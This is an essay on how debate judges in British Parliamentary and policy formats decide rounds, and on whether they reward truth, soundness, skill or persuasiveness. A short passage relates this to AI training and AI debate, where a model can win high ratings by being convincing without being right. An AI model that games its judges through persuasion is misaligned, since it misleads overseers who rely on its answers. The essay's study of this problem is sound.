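# Competitive debate judging as a precedent for rewarding persuasion

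## What does a debate judge decide?

In competitive debating, teams argue for and against a set statement, and a judge decides which team argued best. Debaters call the statement the motion or, in much American usage, the resolution. Schools and universities around the world debate in many formats. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC, or "Worlds") use British Parliamentary debate. Policy debate is an older American format that involves months of research. In both formats, teams must argue the side they are given, whether or not they believe it.

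A debate judge's decision is about the team, not the position it defends. A judge who gives the win to a team defending a lower voting age has not found that the voting age should be lower, though newcomers often read the result that way.

### A British Parliamentary round

Four teams of two people take part. The opening and closing government teams support the motion, and the opening and closing opposition teams argue against it. Motions contain the phrase "This House", which comes from the House of Commons. *Debating at Oxford Schools* (Puthucheary and Gyula, 2025) gives the example "This House would lower the voting age to 16".

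Senior judges write the motion and announce it 15 minutes before the round, along with the draw, which sets each team's position. Until the round starts, the two partners on a team may talk only to each other, without coaches or the internet. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), which senior judges first compiled for the 2015 championship in Malaysia, allows seven minutes for each of the eight speeches. Between the first and last minutes of a speech, opponents may offer a "point of information", a question or comment of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker chooses which to accept.

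Government and opposition speakers alternate, with the two opening teams giving the first four speeches and the two closing teams the last four. Judges rank all four teams from first to fourth, so the two teams on a side are rivals, and the opening government can come first while the closing government comes last. A closing team must therefore support the same side as its opening team, without contradicting it, while adding something new that matters more. At Worlds, the four places earn three, two, one and zero points. These add up over the preliminary rounds, traditionally nine, and decide which teams reach the knockout stage. The judges on a panel try to agree on the ranking, and vote if they cannot.

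WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021, and the senior judges of the 2026 championship in Sofia made the latest revisions. The basic format of the round is much older than either edition.

### A policy round

Here there are only two teams, again of two people each: the affirmative, which supports the resolution, and the negative. They usually debate a single resolution for a whole academic year, so they arrive with files of evidence. *The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008), a textbook for beginners, gives the example of a resolution that Congress should establish an education policy to significantly raise achievement in secondary schools.

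The affirmative picks one policy that fits that description, called the plan, and does not have to defend the others. It argues that a serious problem exists, that present arrangements will not solve it, and that the plan will. The negative can dispute any of this. It can also argue that the plan would do harm elsewhere, that another proposal would work better, that the plan rests on a mistaken assumption, or that the plan falls outside the resolution.

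At the National Debate Tournament (2026), an American college championship, each debater gives a nine-minute constructive speech, which builds the case, and a six-minute rebuttal, which defends it. After every constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. The speeches and cross-examinations total 72 minutes, and each team also has ten minutes of preparation time to use as it likes.

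Debaters should cite the author, publication, date and page of their evidence, in enough detail for others to find the source. If a judge decides that a team has distorted or falsified evidence, that team loses and the offending speaker scores zero. These rules protect the accuracy of quotations but don't ensure that the quoted expert was right.

At the end the judge must name one side as the "sole winner". The judge cannot declare a tie or decide that neither team proved its point. If the judge has not decided within 2 hours and 45 minutes of the official start of a preliminary round, a coin toss settles the ballot instead.

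### Four things a judge could score

The most obvious thing to score in the voting-age debate is whether the motion is true, meaning whether 16-year-olds should have the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim about what a country should do can be true in the way that a claim about its population can. Here, "true" means only that the motion is the right answer, the one a fair-minded person would reach with all the facts and unlimited time.

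Soundness is a property of arguments, not motions. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a speaker argues that 16-year-olds should vote because they all pay income tax and everyone who pays income tax should vote. The conclusion follows, but the argument is unsound because not every 16-year-old pays income tax. The voting age might still be too high. Debaters, like other people, often make bad arguments for correct conclusions.

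A debater's skill includes finding the best available argument in 15 minutes, explaining it clearly, anticipating the reply and spending time on the most important points. Seawolf Debate's *How To Debate*, a short guide from the University of Alaska Anchorage, divides what judges assess into "matter", meaning the quality of argument, support and refutation, and "manner", which includes teamwork and strategy as well as presentation. A debater can show a great deal of skill in defending a hopeless position.

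Persuasiveness is about the effect on a listener. One way to measure it is to ask real listeners. *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* summarises a study of 37 televised debates in Denmark, in which pollsters asked representative audiences for their view of the issue before and after each debate. The study's tentative conclusion was that fair and thoughtful arguers were likely to win such contests. Tournament judges almost never poll listeners. Instead, they estimate the effect on a listener whom the rules or the judges themselves describe. In British Parliamentary debate, that listener is the "ordinary intelligent voter". In policy debate, each judge states their own view of what should decide a round.

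These four targets often coincide, because true premises are easier to defend than false ones and a skilful debater will usually prefer them. But a single invented statistic can make them diverge. Suppose a government speaker makes up a figure for turnout among young voters, states it confidently and builds a good argument on it. The argument is unsound, but it may also be the most persuasive one in the round. Puthucheary and Gyula point out that the judge cannot look the number up during the debate and must ignore any specialist knowledge that would confirm or refute it. They conclude that statistics are worth less than debaters imagine, because nobody in the room can verify them. This advice is sensible and limits the damage, but it also implies that judges are not scoring soundness in the strict sense, since they often cannot check whether a premise is true.

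Snider says more bluntly that policy debate judges do not "evaluate the validity of arguments" but determine which team was most persuasive. This seems right as a description of what the ballot is for. Taken literally, it is too strong, because it is hard to see how anyone could judge persuasiveness without sometimes noticing that a conclusion does not follow.

### Truth, skill or movement

Steven Johnson, a debate coach who wrote *Winning Debates*, a guide to the Worlds format, distinguishes three models of judging, which he calls "truth of motion", "skill of debaters" and "movement". He prefers movement, and the case for it is strongest in a round with four teams.

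Under the truth-of-motion model, the judge decides at the end whether the motion stands or falls. This is roughly what a jury or a legislature does, so it comes naturally to a first-time judge. But a British Parliamentary judge has to rank four teams, and deciding that the motion stands doesn't determine which of the two government teams won.

The skill-of-debaters model does produce a ranking, but skill has many components, and a judge who scores them all can drift into ticking boxes. WUDC warns judges against several versions of this, such as marking a team down because it put its arguments in the wrong order or because its good points all came from one speaker. Judges should assess how a speech affected the question under debate, so a speech that stops after five minutes is not worse for being short. Even a one-minute speech could win, according to its manual, though it would be "very,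 very hard".

Under the movement model, the judge asks how far each team shifted the listener towards the side it had to defend. Real judges do not use numbers, but as an illustration, a listener might start out 30% confident that the voting age should be lowered. The opening government's speeches raise that to 50%, and the opening opposition's pull it back to 45%. The closing government lifts it to 60%, and the closing opposition returns it to 50%. The teams have moved the listener by 20, 5, 15 and 10 points, so the opening government comes first, the closing government second, the closing opposition third and the opening opposition last. The listener ends up undecided, so the judge has ranked every team without reaching a verdict on the motion.

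Skill still matters under this model, but only through its effect on the listener. A team with the less popular side can win by moving the listener from firm disbelief to real doubt, even if the listener never agrees with it.

A weakness of the model is that the result depends on the listener's starting view. A listener who is already 95% convinced of the motion leaves the government almost nothing to gain. If that starting view is the judge's own, a team's chances depend on which judge it gets. This is one reason the British Parliamentary rules specify a listener with no settled view of the topic. Even such a listener may not give both teams an equal chance. Buckley and Taylor, writing for the debating society at Monash University, observe that some motions are uneven by nature, because some ideas are simply good or bad. An open-minded listener will be easier to move towards the good ones.

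### Why tournaments do not score the truth

The need to rank four teams is a technical objection to scoring truth. A deeper objection, which also applies to debates between two teams, comes from how debaters get their sides.

If a debate judge always knew which side was right and voted for it, the draw for sides would decide the result, whatever the teams said. For example, if two equally able teams debated lowering the voting age, and it really should be lowered, the team drawn as government would win. The government would still win if the opposition were far better, with stronger arguments and an answer to everything the government said.

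Policy debaters argue the affirmative in half their debates and the negative in the other half, on the same resolution. At the National Debate Tournament, teams must win at least five of eight debates to reach the elimination rounds. If infallible judges voted on the truth of the resolution, the same side would win every debate, so every team would finish with four wins and four losses and nobody would qualify. If the organisers held the elimination rounds anyway, a coin flip would often determine the winner, because that is how sides are assigned when two teams have not already met and cannot agree on who takes which.

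Real policy rounds are a little more forgiving than this, because the affirmative chooses its own plan and could look for a good one. Judges who scored truth would then reward the skill of finding good plans, but a negative team that met a good plan would still lose, however well it argued.

In British Parliamentary debate, an infallible judge could rank the two teams on the correct side first and second, and use ability only to separate teams on the same side. The best of the four teams would then earn three points when assigned the correct side and one when assigned the wrong side, while the weakest would earn two or zero. On average, the best team would earn two points and the weakest team one point, compared with three and zero if the judge ranked by ability alone. Ability would still affect the ranking, but even the weakest team would beat the best team whenever the weakest was on the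 correct side and the best was on the wrong side.

Scoring soundness does not avoid the problem. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so no sound argument exists for a false motion, and a strict judge of soundness would never accept a complete case from the team assigned to defend it. A judge can fairly assess the parts of a case instead. Puthucheary and Gyula note that there are usually good arguments on both sides of a motion, and that the side with the more important ones should prevail. A team opposing a higher minimum wage can argue soundly that some workers would lose their jobs, even if the increase would be worth it overall. Good debates are largely about weighing such arguments against each other, which both teams can do well.

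The argument so far assumes a judge who knows the truth. If that judge voted for the true side, the result would depend on which side each team was assigned. Actual judges have only opinions, and WUDC objects that if they followed their own views, results would depend on who was judging as much as on how the teams performed, and one side would become much harder to win from.

Organisers also try to prevent the problem by choosing motions that are "equally winnable" for both sides. WUDC asks motion-setters to think through how the whole debate will run, and to remember that a motion can be balanced between novices but lopsided between experts. However, a motion can be equally winnable in an hour-long debate and still have a clear right answer for anyone who studies it for a year.

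Tournaments have good reason to set aside whether the motion is true, because they exist to find and train good debaters. Developers of AI systems must choose among the same targets for a different purpose. They train language models partly by rewarding answers that a human or machine judge rates highly, and a model that argues for its answers can earn a high rating by being right or by being convincing. In one proposed method, called AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The people running the debate want to find the correct answer more than the better debater, and a tournament ballot is designed not to give the correct answer. What can developers learn from the long practice of rewarding persuasion when they decide what to reward in an AI system that argues?

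## What are British Parliamentary judges told to reward?

For more than three decades, the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) had a constitution but no single document explaining how judges should decide a round. Judges relied on intuition and the habits of their home circuit, and talented newcomers without an experienced coach could not look up the standard they had to meet. WUDC gave these problems as its reasons for compiling the 2015 manual, which took much of its content from guidelines that earlier judging teams had written for their own tournaments.

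Judges have kept revising it. According to Liga Universitaria's *Manual para debatientes y personas juezas* (2025), a Spanish-language adaptation, the judging team of every championship from 2016 to 2020 made changes, and the Korea 2021 team then overhauled the text with the 2022 and 2023 teams. The 2015 wording still circulates in English, and a Canadian debating union put a copy online in 2023. The Spanish manual follows the overhauled text but lists no WUDC judging team after 2023's, so it may lack the changes that WUDC made for Sofia in 2026. Both versions have the same central standard, though some of the surrounding rules have changed.

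In the 2015 wording, teams win by being "persuasive with respect to the burdens" their side carries, as long as they follow the format's rules. A burden is what a team must show to establish its side, and a speech that doesn't address it gets no credit, however brilliant. If the motion is that the state should prioritise law-abiding citizens for vaccination in a major epidemic, the government has to defend that priority in epidemics, but it does not have to show that law-abiding citizens should always come first or that nobody else should get a vaccine. Teams also take on burdens through their own arguments. An opposition team that objects to assassination because it is illegal must explain why that makes it illegitimate, particularly once the government has admitted that it is illegal.

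The reference to the rules excludes some speeches that would persuade almost anyone. The last speaker in a round could do very well by making a new argument that nobody has time to answer, so judges ignore new arguments in that speech. WUDC compares making one to a footballer picking up the ball and carrying it into the goal.

Debaters can also argue about what makes a policy good. WUDC warns judges not to assume that the best policy is the one with the best consequences. If the motion is to invade North Korea and the opposition shows that war is always wrong, whatever its benefits, the government's list of benefits counts for little until the government explains why benefits matter. In the overhauled text, as Liga Universitaria gives it, judges first look for a criterion that all the teams accept, openly or implicitly, and then for the one a team has defended best. They ask what an ordinary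 voter would consider important only as a last resort. A judge may therefore have to decide a round by a standard they reject.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

Under WUDC's rules, judges must imagine a listener called the ordinary intelligent voter. In the 2015 text, this person reads newspapers often and in depth but does not read technical journals, roughly like a bright student whose degree is unrelated to the motion. The voter knows that Russia is a major oil producer but not how the Iraqi government is moving its troops. The voter also comes from no particular country, so a speaker must explain a local example even if everyone in the room grew up nearby.

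Debaters were already arguing about how much this listener should know. In *An apologia for knowledge in debating*, Shengwu Li (2012), whom WUDC later listed among the manual's authors, proposed that judges treat teams as though they read front-page news every few days and a good newspaper almost cover to cover about once a week. Teams would be assumed to remember this reading imperfectly. A commenter on Li's post preferred the front page alone, arguing that motions drawn from the inside pages reward whoever can cite the names and regions, even if the outline of the story is enough to follow the debate.

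The overhauled text is closer to the commenter's view. Liga Universitaria describes a voter who regularly read the front page and world news of major international outlets in the year before the championship, but did not memorise them. This voter knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons but not how the tests turned out, so a speaker can mention the tests without explanation but has to argue for any claim about their results.

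The "ordinary voter" whom speakers must persuade is ordinary only in what they know, and WUDC concedes that this voter is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world people". They have no opinion on the motion, can follow a complicated argument once someone explains it and, in the 2015 wording, are not "convinced by sophistry, deception or logical fallacies". A confident speaker with a moving story may still fail to persuade them, because appeals to emotion or authority get little credit unless they bear rationally on the argument.

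Judges therefore may not reward "irrational rabble-rousing" on the grounds that a voter would have fallen for it. WUDC objects that such reasoning leads to irrational conclusions, and that judges who use it usually overestimate how much cleverer they are than the voter. Judges must assess how far a speech should move a careful listener who knows roughly what is in the news, rather than predict how many listeners it would win over.

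Philosophers and lawyers have imagined similar people. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing a "universal audience" of all reasonable people, as the speaker imagines them. A theorist can then grade arguments by the quality of the audience that would accept them, without first settling which conclusions are true. A common objection is that speakers will base this audience on their own idea of what is reasonable. Debate judges have the same problem because they are likely to imagine a voter who reasons much as they do. WUDC's list of traits reduces the problem but can't remove it.

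The law's reasonable person also represents how people should behave rather than how they usually do, so a driver who checks the mirrors as rarely as everyone else may still be negligent. However, a court hears evidence before it applies the standard. When English courts test whether a judge appeared biased, they imagine a "fair-minded and informed observer" who has considered the facts. The voter a debate judge imagines can draw only on the speeches and what they remember from the newspapers.

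The voter also has a trait that is more about fairness than good reasoning. In the overhauled text, as Liga Universitaria gives it, judges in this role do not regard either side of the debate as indefensible. A careful thinker sometimes concludes that one side is indefensible, and is sometimes right. Judges at a tournament can't take that view, because teams have to defend whichever side the draw gives them.

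This role is so hard that experienced debaters doubt whether real lay people should take it on. Monash Debaters' *Not a judgement call* criticises the "fetishising" of the layperson because judging a high-level round requires a quick grasp of complex ideas and much faster note-taking than most jobs do. Tournaments therefore train experts to judge as an intelligent non-expert would, and researchers have since given the same role to language models. Some contests ask judges to imagine a more realistic listener. The Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook* tells judges of its American contest to take the perspective of the "average American voter".

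### Analysis and style

WUDC divides persuasiveness into analysis and style. Analysis is the reasons a speaker gives for thinking an argument is true and important, and style is the clarity and rhetorical force of the explanation. The 2015 text referred to the "number" of plausible reasons, even though it also warned against counting arguments. The corresponding sentence in the Liga Universitaria text omits the word, which seems an improvement because a judge who counts reasons will reward fast talkers.

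Judges combine analysis and style in a way that is closer to multiplying than to adding separate marks. A beautifully delivered sentence that gives no reason for anything is worth nothing, and so is a good reason that the judge cannot understand. Style can still matter a lot. WUDC contrasts a speaker who predicts more "subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups" with one who says that the policy will push some of the poorest people in society into life-threatening poverty. The plainer version deserves more credit because it better conveys what is at stake.

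Under the overhauled text, judges in such cases ask whether the speaker's choice of style conveyed any additional information. Saying "delta" instead of "change" conveys none, so it earns no credit. The test works well for jargon but less well for emotion. A vivid description of a hungry child may add no information about how many children will go hungry, yet it can remind a listener why the number matters, and WUDC wants judges to credit that. Judges will probably disagree about which descriptions qualify.

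The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), a contest for secondary-school students, uses much of the same language. In its 2023 training, WSDC told judges to decide, as the ordinary intelligent voter, which team did most to persuade them "by reasoned argument". Rocío Abril, in a briefing for World Schools judges, likewise asks them to decide as an average, intelligent listener would, without using specialist knowledge.

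World Schools judges score style separately, though. *Norms in World Schools Debate* (2023), a guide for American tournaments, gives 40% of the marks to content, 40% to style and 20% to strategy, and the team with the higher total wins. Suppose one team's speeches each get 27 for content, 31 for style and 14 for strategy, for a total of 72, while the other team's each get 29, 28 and 14, for a total of 71. The first team wins despite its weaker content. A British Parliamentary judge could also prefer the first team, but would have to explain how its delivery made its reasons more convincing, not just say that it had better style.

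The Oxford Schools competition, a British Parliamentary contest, used to mark style, content and strategy separately. Puthucheary and Gyula describe the end of that practice as perhaps the most significant change since the previous edition of their guide.

### Unanswered and implausible claims

Teams often leave arguments unanswered, and judges must decide what those arguments are worth. Under the 2015 text, any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory is "at least somewhat persuasive", and judges should credit it unless another team rebuts it. If the opening government makes a good case and every other team ignores it, the case keeps the force it had when the speaker made it.

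Judges may not dismiss a claim because they disagree with it or see a flaw in it, and they may not complete an argument that a speaker only hinted at. In a debate on legalising drugs, for example, the remark that some drugs are less harmful than others is not yet an argument. Opponents can safely ignore it, even if the judge could easily turn it into one.

Unlike many policy judges, British Parliamentary judges do not automatically treat an unanswered argument as true. Puthucheary and Gyula give the example of a team that opposes pandemic lockdowns because they might set off a revolution. A revolution is possible but extremely unlikely, so judges discount the argument even if no other team points this out. Under WUDC's slightly more cautious 2015 text, judges cannot disregard a seriously implausible argument that nobody has rebutted, but they may give it very little weight. The two approaches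 will lead to the same ranking in most rounds. They could differ when a team builds its whole case on the implausible claim, because WUDC expects the other side to answer such a case, and "speakers can't expect judges to refute claims for them".

The overhauled text puts more pressure on teams to respond. Liga Universitaria tells judges to treat an opponent's main points as conceded if a team had the chance to answer them and did not. This appears to conflict with Puthucheary and Gyula's statement, in the same year, that the format does not treat unanswered arguments as conceded. The two are consistent if a concession only prevents the team from disputing the point later, and the judge still decides how much the point proves. An assertion with no supporting reason earns little credit in any case.

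It is unclear how well the ban on sophistry works, because the imagined voter sees through fallacies but the judge may not supply a missing rebuttal. For example, a speaker might argue that a new law worked because crime fell after it passed. A careful listener would notice the gap at once, but if nobody objects, the judge must choose between giving the argument little weight, as the voter would, and giving it full weight to avoid intervening. The most workable reading is that judges can act on glaring errors without help but must leave subtler ones, including most skilled sophistry, to the debaters.

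### Comparing teams in pairs

Puthucheary and Gyula tell judges to rank the four teams by comparing each one directly with the other three, which makes six comparisons in all. In each comparison, the judge considers how well the two teams answered each other and whose arguments were better. The team that wins all three of its comparisons comes first, and the team that wins two comes second.

Comparing the teams in pairs gives a clean ranking only if the six results are consistent. The opening government might beat the closing opposition, which never dealt with its main argument. The closing opposition might beat the opening opposition by having better material on the same side. The opening opposition might beat the opening government through direct rebuttal. Each judgement is reasonable, but together they form a loop. If every comparison has a winner, there are 64 possible sets of results,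 and only 24 of them put the four teams in order. A judge who places all four teams on one overall scale of persuasiveness can't produce a loop, which may be why both guides tell judges to assess teams holistically as well as by comparison.

Some pairs of teams hardly get to debate each other. The opening government has finished speaking before the closing opposition begins, and can reply only if the closing opposition accepts its points of information. Judges then have to estimate how well each team's arguments would have stood up to rebuttals that were never made. WUDC calls this a last resort, because it relies on the judge's own reasoning.

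Under the overhauled text, a closing team's attack on an opening team should not affect the comparison between the two opening teams. This is fair, since the opening opposition should not gain from work that the closing opposition did. But it also means that a judge who learns during the round that an argument is bad may still have to count it as good when comparing the opening teams.

### Where truth drops out

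WUDC defines analysis as reasons for thinking that an argument is true, so judges consider truth in a sense. But the imagined voter thinks unusually carefully and has only a newspaper reader's knowledge, so they can judge an argument's reasoning much better than its premises. They can reject a claim that contradicts common knowledge, such as that Syria is in South America. For other claims, they can ask only whether the premise sounds plausible and whether anyone has challenged it.

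Judges often know far more than this and have to set that knowledge aside. The rule can deny a speaker credit for something true. A speaker who mentions the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue, without explaining it has made "some clever sounding noises", in WUDC's phrase, even if the judge is an economist who understood perfectly. The rule can also let a speaker get credit for something false. Puthucheary and Gyula illustrate the need for explanation with the premise that looser monetary policy reduces a country's exports, and write that a team can get credit for explaining the process in plain language. The textbook effect is the opposite, because lower interest rates tend to weaken the currency and make exports cheaper abroad. The mistake is harmless in a guide to debating, but in a round, a fluent explanation of the mistaken version could earn credit from a judge who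 knew it was wrong.

Suppose the opening government in the voting-age debate invents a turnout figure. The speaker says that another country recently lowered its voting age to 16 and that 85% of its 16- and 17-year-olds voted in the next election. The speaker adds that schools helped pupils to register and that friends went to the polls together. One judge has studied that election and knows that the real figure was 55%. The ordinary intelligent voter doesn't know this and would find 85% surprising but not wildly implausible.

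If nobody challenges the figure, the judge has to credit it. The number alone would count for little, but the speaker has given reasons for it, and it supports the claim that young people would use the vote, which the government needs to show. In a close round, the false statistic could decide the result.

Now suppose the opening opposition replies only that the figure was 55%. The judge knows that this is correct but is not allowed to prefer it for that reason. The voter has heard two unsupported numbers and cannot check either. Li warned that in disputes of this kind judges often have "no better metric than to trust whoever sounded more convincing". Delivery may then settle a question of fact, although it should count only through the reasons it conveys.

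A better reply would give the voter grounds for doubt. The opposition could point out that voters in their early twenties usually turn out at low rates, that 16-year-olds are unlikely to be so different, and that the novelty of a first election would wear off. The judge can credit all of this, which makes the government's argument much weaker. The judge then rightly discounts the false figure, but the same reply would have done just as much damage if 85% had been correct, because it works by making the number less believable. The judge does not use their private knowledge that the number is false.

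Which team replies also matters. Suppose the opening opposition misses the problem and the closing opposition gives this reply two speeches later. The judge credits the closing opposition when comparing it with the opening government. Under the overhauled rules, though, the opening government can still beat the opening opposition partly because of a statistic that everyone in the room now has reason to doubt.

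Judges have more freedom when a team contradicts itself. For example, one government speaker might promise a turnout of 85%, and a partner might later argue that the change is safe because hardly any 16-year-olds will vote. Under the overhauled rules, judges should ignore the second argument, even if no opponent has noticed the contradiction. They may also decide that the contradiction has weakened the first argument. Judges can detect inconsistency from the speeches alone, but they can't detect a consistent lie about an obscure fact that way, so the voter's supposed immunity to deception is quite limited.

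WUDC has a reasonable case against letting judges use what they know. A team's result would then depend on whether its judge happened to have studied that election. Honest debaters would also suffer, because judges have mistaken beliefs about subjects they think they know. The drawback is that the rules give a team little protection against a confident opponent who invents facts, unless the team can explain why those facts are unlikely.

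Li thought that the people who set motions should deal with much of this before the round begins. They should avoid debates that depend on disputed facts, so that both sides accept the same facts and neither gains an advantage from knowing more. If a single fact would transform the debate, they can give it to everyone. Organisers of the European championship in Galway did this for a motion to ban European Union arms companies from selling outside the EU. They used a slide to tell all the teams that those companies supplied more than a fifth of the world market.

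Commenters on Li's post doubted that this would be enough. One dreaded making most of the judges at a European championship sit through "horrible lie-fests about the situation in South Sudan". The same commenter thought that debaters given such motions know only basic facts and make up the rest. They recalled winning a debate about Sri Lanka by more or less taking a case about Hamas and changing the name to the Tamil Tigers.

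## What are policy debate judges told to reward?

Policy debate has no equivalent of the ordinary intelligent voter. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) has six rules for the high-school policy event. They cover the resolution, who may enter, the order and length of speeches, prompting, electronic devices and timekeeping, but not how the judge should pick a winner.

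Judges decide for themselves what to reward. Many post a short statement of what decides a round for them, called a paradigm, on Tabroom.com, a website that tournaments use. Debaters read it before the round and adjust. James Fishback, a former debater, gives two routine examples in *At high school debates, debate is no longer allowed* (2023). Debaters slow down if the judge dislikes fast talking, and they spend longer explaining why an argument matters if the judge emphasises "impacts". A team could give the same speeches to two judges, win one round and lose the other, and have no grounds to complain about either decision.

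Coaches and scholars argued about judging paradigms for decades. *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) reports that tournaments first produced the stock-issues model and then a series of rivals. Few judges now fit one model exactly, but the models explain most of what judges write about themselves.

### Six judging paradigms

A stock-issues judge requires the affirmative to prove four things: harm, inherency (the harm will persist without the plan), solvency (the plan will fix it) and topicality (the plan fits the resolution). If the affirmative fails on any of these, the negative wins. No single person proposed this model. Woods, in *Changing the Game?*, relates it to stasis, an ancient theory about the points a speaker has to prove in a controversy. Aristotle presented the theory and Hermagoras developed it.

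A policymaker judge imagines being a legislator who must choose between courses of action. Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer were among the main defenders of this model. The affirmative can satisfy the whole checklist and still lose to a "disadvantage" (a harm the plan would cause) or a "counterplan" (a better proposal). Corbit (2017), in *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, thinks this role gives students good practice because they have to deal with costs, ethics and the interests of different groups.

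David Zarefsky, who coached debate at Northwestern University, proposed the hypothesis-testing model of judging in the 1970s. His *Argument as Hypothesis-Testing* (reprinted in 2014) compares the judge to a scientist and the resolution to a claim under test. The scientist does not accept the claim until it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and the negative's job is to make those attempts. The negative therefore has the benefit of the doubt and wins if the judge ends up unsure.

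Hypothesis testing differs most clearly from policymaking when the negative proposes an alternative. Suppose the affirmative's plan is for Congress to pay for maths tutors in secondary schools, and the negative replies that the states could pay for the same tutors. A policymaker asks which proposal is better. A hypothesis tester notices that the benefits come from tutoring, whoever pays for it, so the affirmative has given no reason why Congress in particular should act.

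The negative can even argue both that the states should pay and that no government should. A legislature could not adopt both positions, but a scientist can test a claim against rival explanations that contradict each other, because any one of them would cast doubt on the claim if it held up. Woods notes that some people worried about negatives contradicting themselves in a single speech.

Hypothesis testing comes closer than the other paradigms to scoring the truth of the resolution, and Goodnight and Mitchell think it strikes the best balance between evidence, inference, testing, truth and judgement. But a debate judge can't run another experiment as a scientist can, and has only the arguments that four students chose to make in one round. A resolution that survives a weak negative team has barely been tested, and it will probably fail in another round. Supporters reply, correctly, that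 people can only reach probable conclusions, but some tests make a conclusion much more probable than others do, and a single round is a fairly poor test.

William Balthrop proposed in 1983 that the judge should be a "critic of argument", who evaluates the debaters' reasoning and can give a weak argument little weight even if nobody attacks it. Corbit objects that this role leaves too much room for intervention, which is a judge's use of knowledge or reasoning that no debater supplied.

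Tabula rasa, Latin for "blank slate", is the opposite approach. The judge tries to bring no opinions into the round and lets the debaters decide even the standard for judging it. If the affirmative says the judge should compare costs and benefits, and the negative agrees or says nothing, that becomes the standard. If the negative argues that justice comes first, the judge decides who won that argument and applies the winner's standard. Walter Ulrich defended tabula rasa in the 1980s, and Corbit describes it as the basis of many college judges' approach.

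Alfred Snider, who wrote the beginners' textbook, argued in the 1980s that debate is a game and that most of the supposed paradigms are only "decision rules", or ways of keeping score. He returned to the idea in McGee's forum *Twenty Years of Gaming* (2003). He thought most American teams and judges already treated debate as a game, knowingly or not, and seldom argued about it in rounds because doing so helped neither side. Debaters can propose new decision rules during a round. In one elimination round at a national championship, a Vermont team asked for a decision based on the language and framework its Kansas opponents had used, though everyone had expected a debate about policy outcomes. Snider welcomed such moves as signs of vitality. He also observed that teams calling their argument a real political act, and "not just a way to win", were almost always still trying to win.

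### The flow and "tech over truth"

Policy judges of nearly every type keep a flow. The judge divides a page or spreadsheet into columns, one for each speech, and writes each reply next to the argument it answers. By the end, the judge can read across a row to see how an argument fared. A blank where a reply should be marks a dropped argument.

Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, a dropped argument is "automatically considered true", even if the judge disagrees with it. Debaters who do not reply at the first opportunity cannot do so later. The team that made the argument must "extend" it by briefly restating it in each of its later speeches, and judges disregard anything missing from the final ones. Dropping an argument does not necessarily lose the round. The affirmative can concede that its plan is expensive and still win by showing that the results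 are worth the money. Snider therefore teaches beginners to use the last rebuttals to pick the issues they are winning and explain why those matter most.

Many policy judges describe their approach as "tech over truth", where "tech" is short for technique and means handling arguments well on the flow. A judge who follows the slogan strictly will credit a false argument that a team extended properly over a true one that the team forgot to extend. British Parliamentary judges, by contrast, can give an unanswered argument very little weight if it is implausible enough.

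Counting silence as agreement helps policy debaters plan, even if the rule sounds perverse. They have a few minutes to decide which of many arguments to answer, and they can't choose sensibly if each judge has a private list of arguments too silly to need a reply. The rule also gives them a strong reason to listen to their opponents.

Fairness is probably a better reason. If the judge thinks of a rebuttal that the negative missed and counts it, the affirmative loses to an argument it had no chance to answer. The help is also likely to be uneven, because people find it easier to see the flaws in conclusions they dislike. A judge with strong views on taxation will notice more gaps in one side's economics than in the other's. The flow offers some protection against this, because the judge has to explain the decision by pointing to what the debaters said, and the debaters can check that explanation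 against their own notes.

The main drawback is that a bad argument takes less time to make than to answer. Suppose a debater makes 36 objections in three minutes, at five seconds each, and each takes 20 seconds to answer properly. The opponents need 12 minutes, which is longer than an entire constructive speech. Some objections will go unanswered, and the debater can build the rest of the round on those. This is one reason policy debaters learned to speak so fast.

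Judges must also decide what counts as an argument. Bryce Piotrowski, a coach, discusses this in the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*. He is writing about Public Forum, another American format for two-person teams, but his point applies wherever judges credit dropped arguments. He imagines a team claiming, without evidence, that large data centres will use so much water that they destroy the environment and cause human extinction. The other team never replies. A judge might still accept the claim, but if it were made shorter and shorter, down to little more than the words "data centers" and "extinction", every reasonable judge would reject it at some point. Piotrowski concludes that every judge intervenes and that the only question is how.

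His own threshold is that the judge must be able to explain the claim, the reason for it and its importance back to the debaters without adding any reasoning. If the judge cannot, there was no argument for the other team to drop. He also points out that judges who pride themselves on not intervening often intervene in a team's favor. They read parts of the evidence that the debater skipped, connect the fragments using their own knowledge of the topic, and credit the team with an argument it never made. His threshold seems right for measuring completeness, but it doesn't exclude a complete argument with a false premise.

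Robert Rowland, who wrote several articles comparing paradigms in the 1980s, criticised tabula rasa more fundamentally. He thought that a judge could not evaluate arguments without bringing some standards to the round, and that one who tried to would cut debating off from what scholars know about good argument. If one team wants the judge to count lives saved and the other wants the judge to respect rights, for example, the judge needs a standard for deciding which team argued better about that. The debaters cannot supply every such standard, because the judge would need a further standard to settle any dispute over the ones they supplied.

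Woods likewise calls perfect blankness "perhaps unrealistic and probably unworkable", because no debate spells out all its assumptions. Judges used to weigh costs and benefits by default unless a team argued otherwise. This fails when one team presents a "critique", an attack on the assumptions or language behind the other team's case, and argues that weighing imaginary policies is a mistake. The teams then disagree about both what to weigh and how to weigh it, and the judge may have to impose an answer.

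A defender of tabula rasa judging can accept most of this. A judge who applies only a minimum of shared standards may still be fairer than one who freely consults their own opinions. The objection is harder to answer if a judge claims to have no standards at all, because the debaters then aren't told which standards will decide the round.

### A false claim that nobody answers

Suppose the affirmative shows that the plan for Congress to pay for maths tutors would help three million students. The negative says that the new jobs would lure away so many teachers that five million other students would have no maths teacher. This is false, and the judge knows of a similar programme that hired mostly retired people and recent graduates, where few teachers left their jobs to join. But the affirmative forgets to reply, and the negative extends the argument to the end of the round.

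A tabula rasa judge votes negative because the affirmative needed to answer and didn't, unless a debater has given some reason to ignore the five million. A judge who sees debate as a game also votes negative, provided that the teams have been playing by a rule of costs and benefits.

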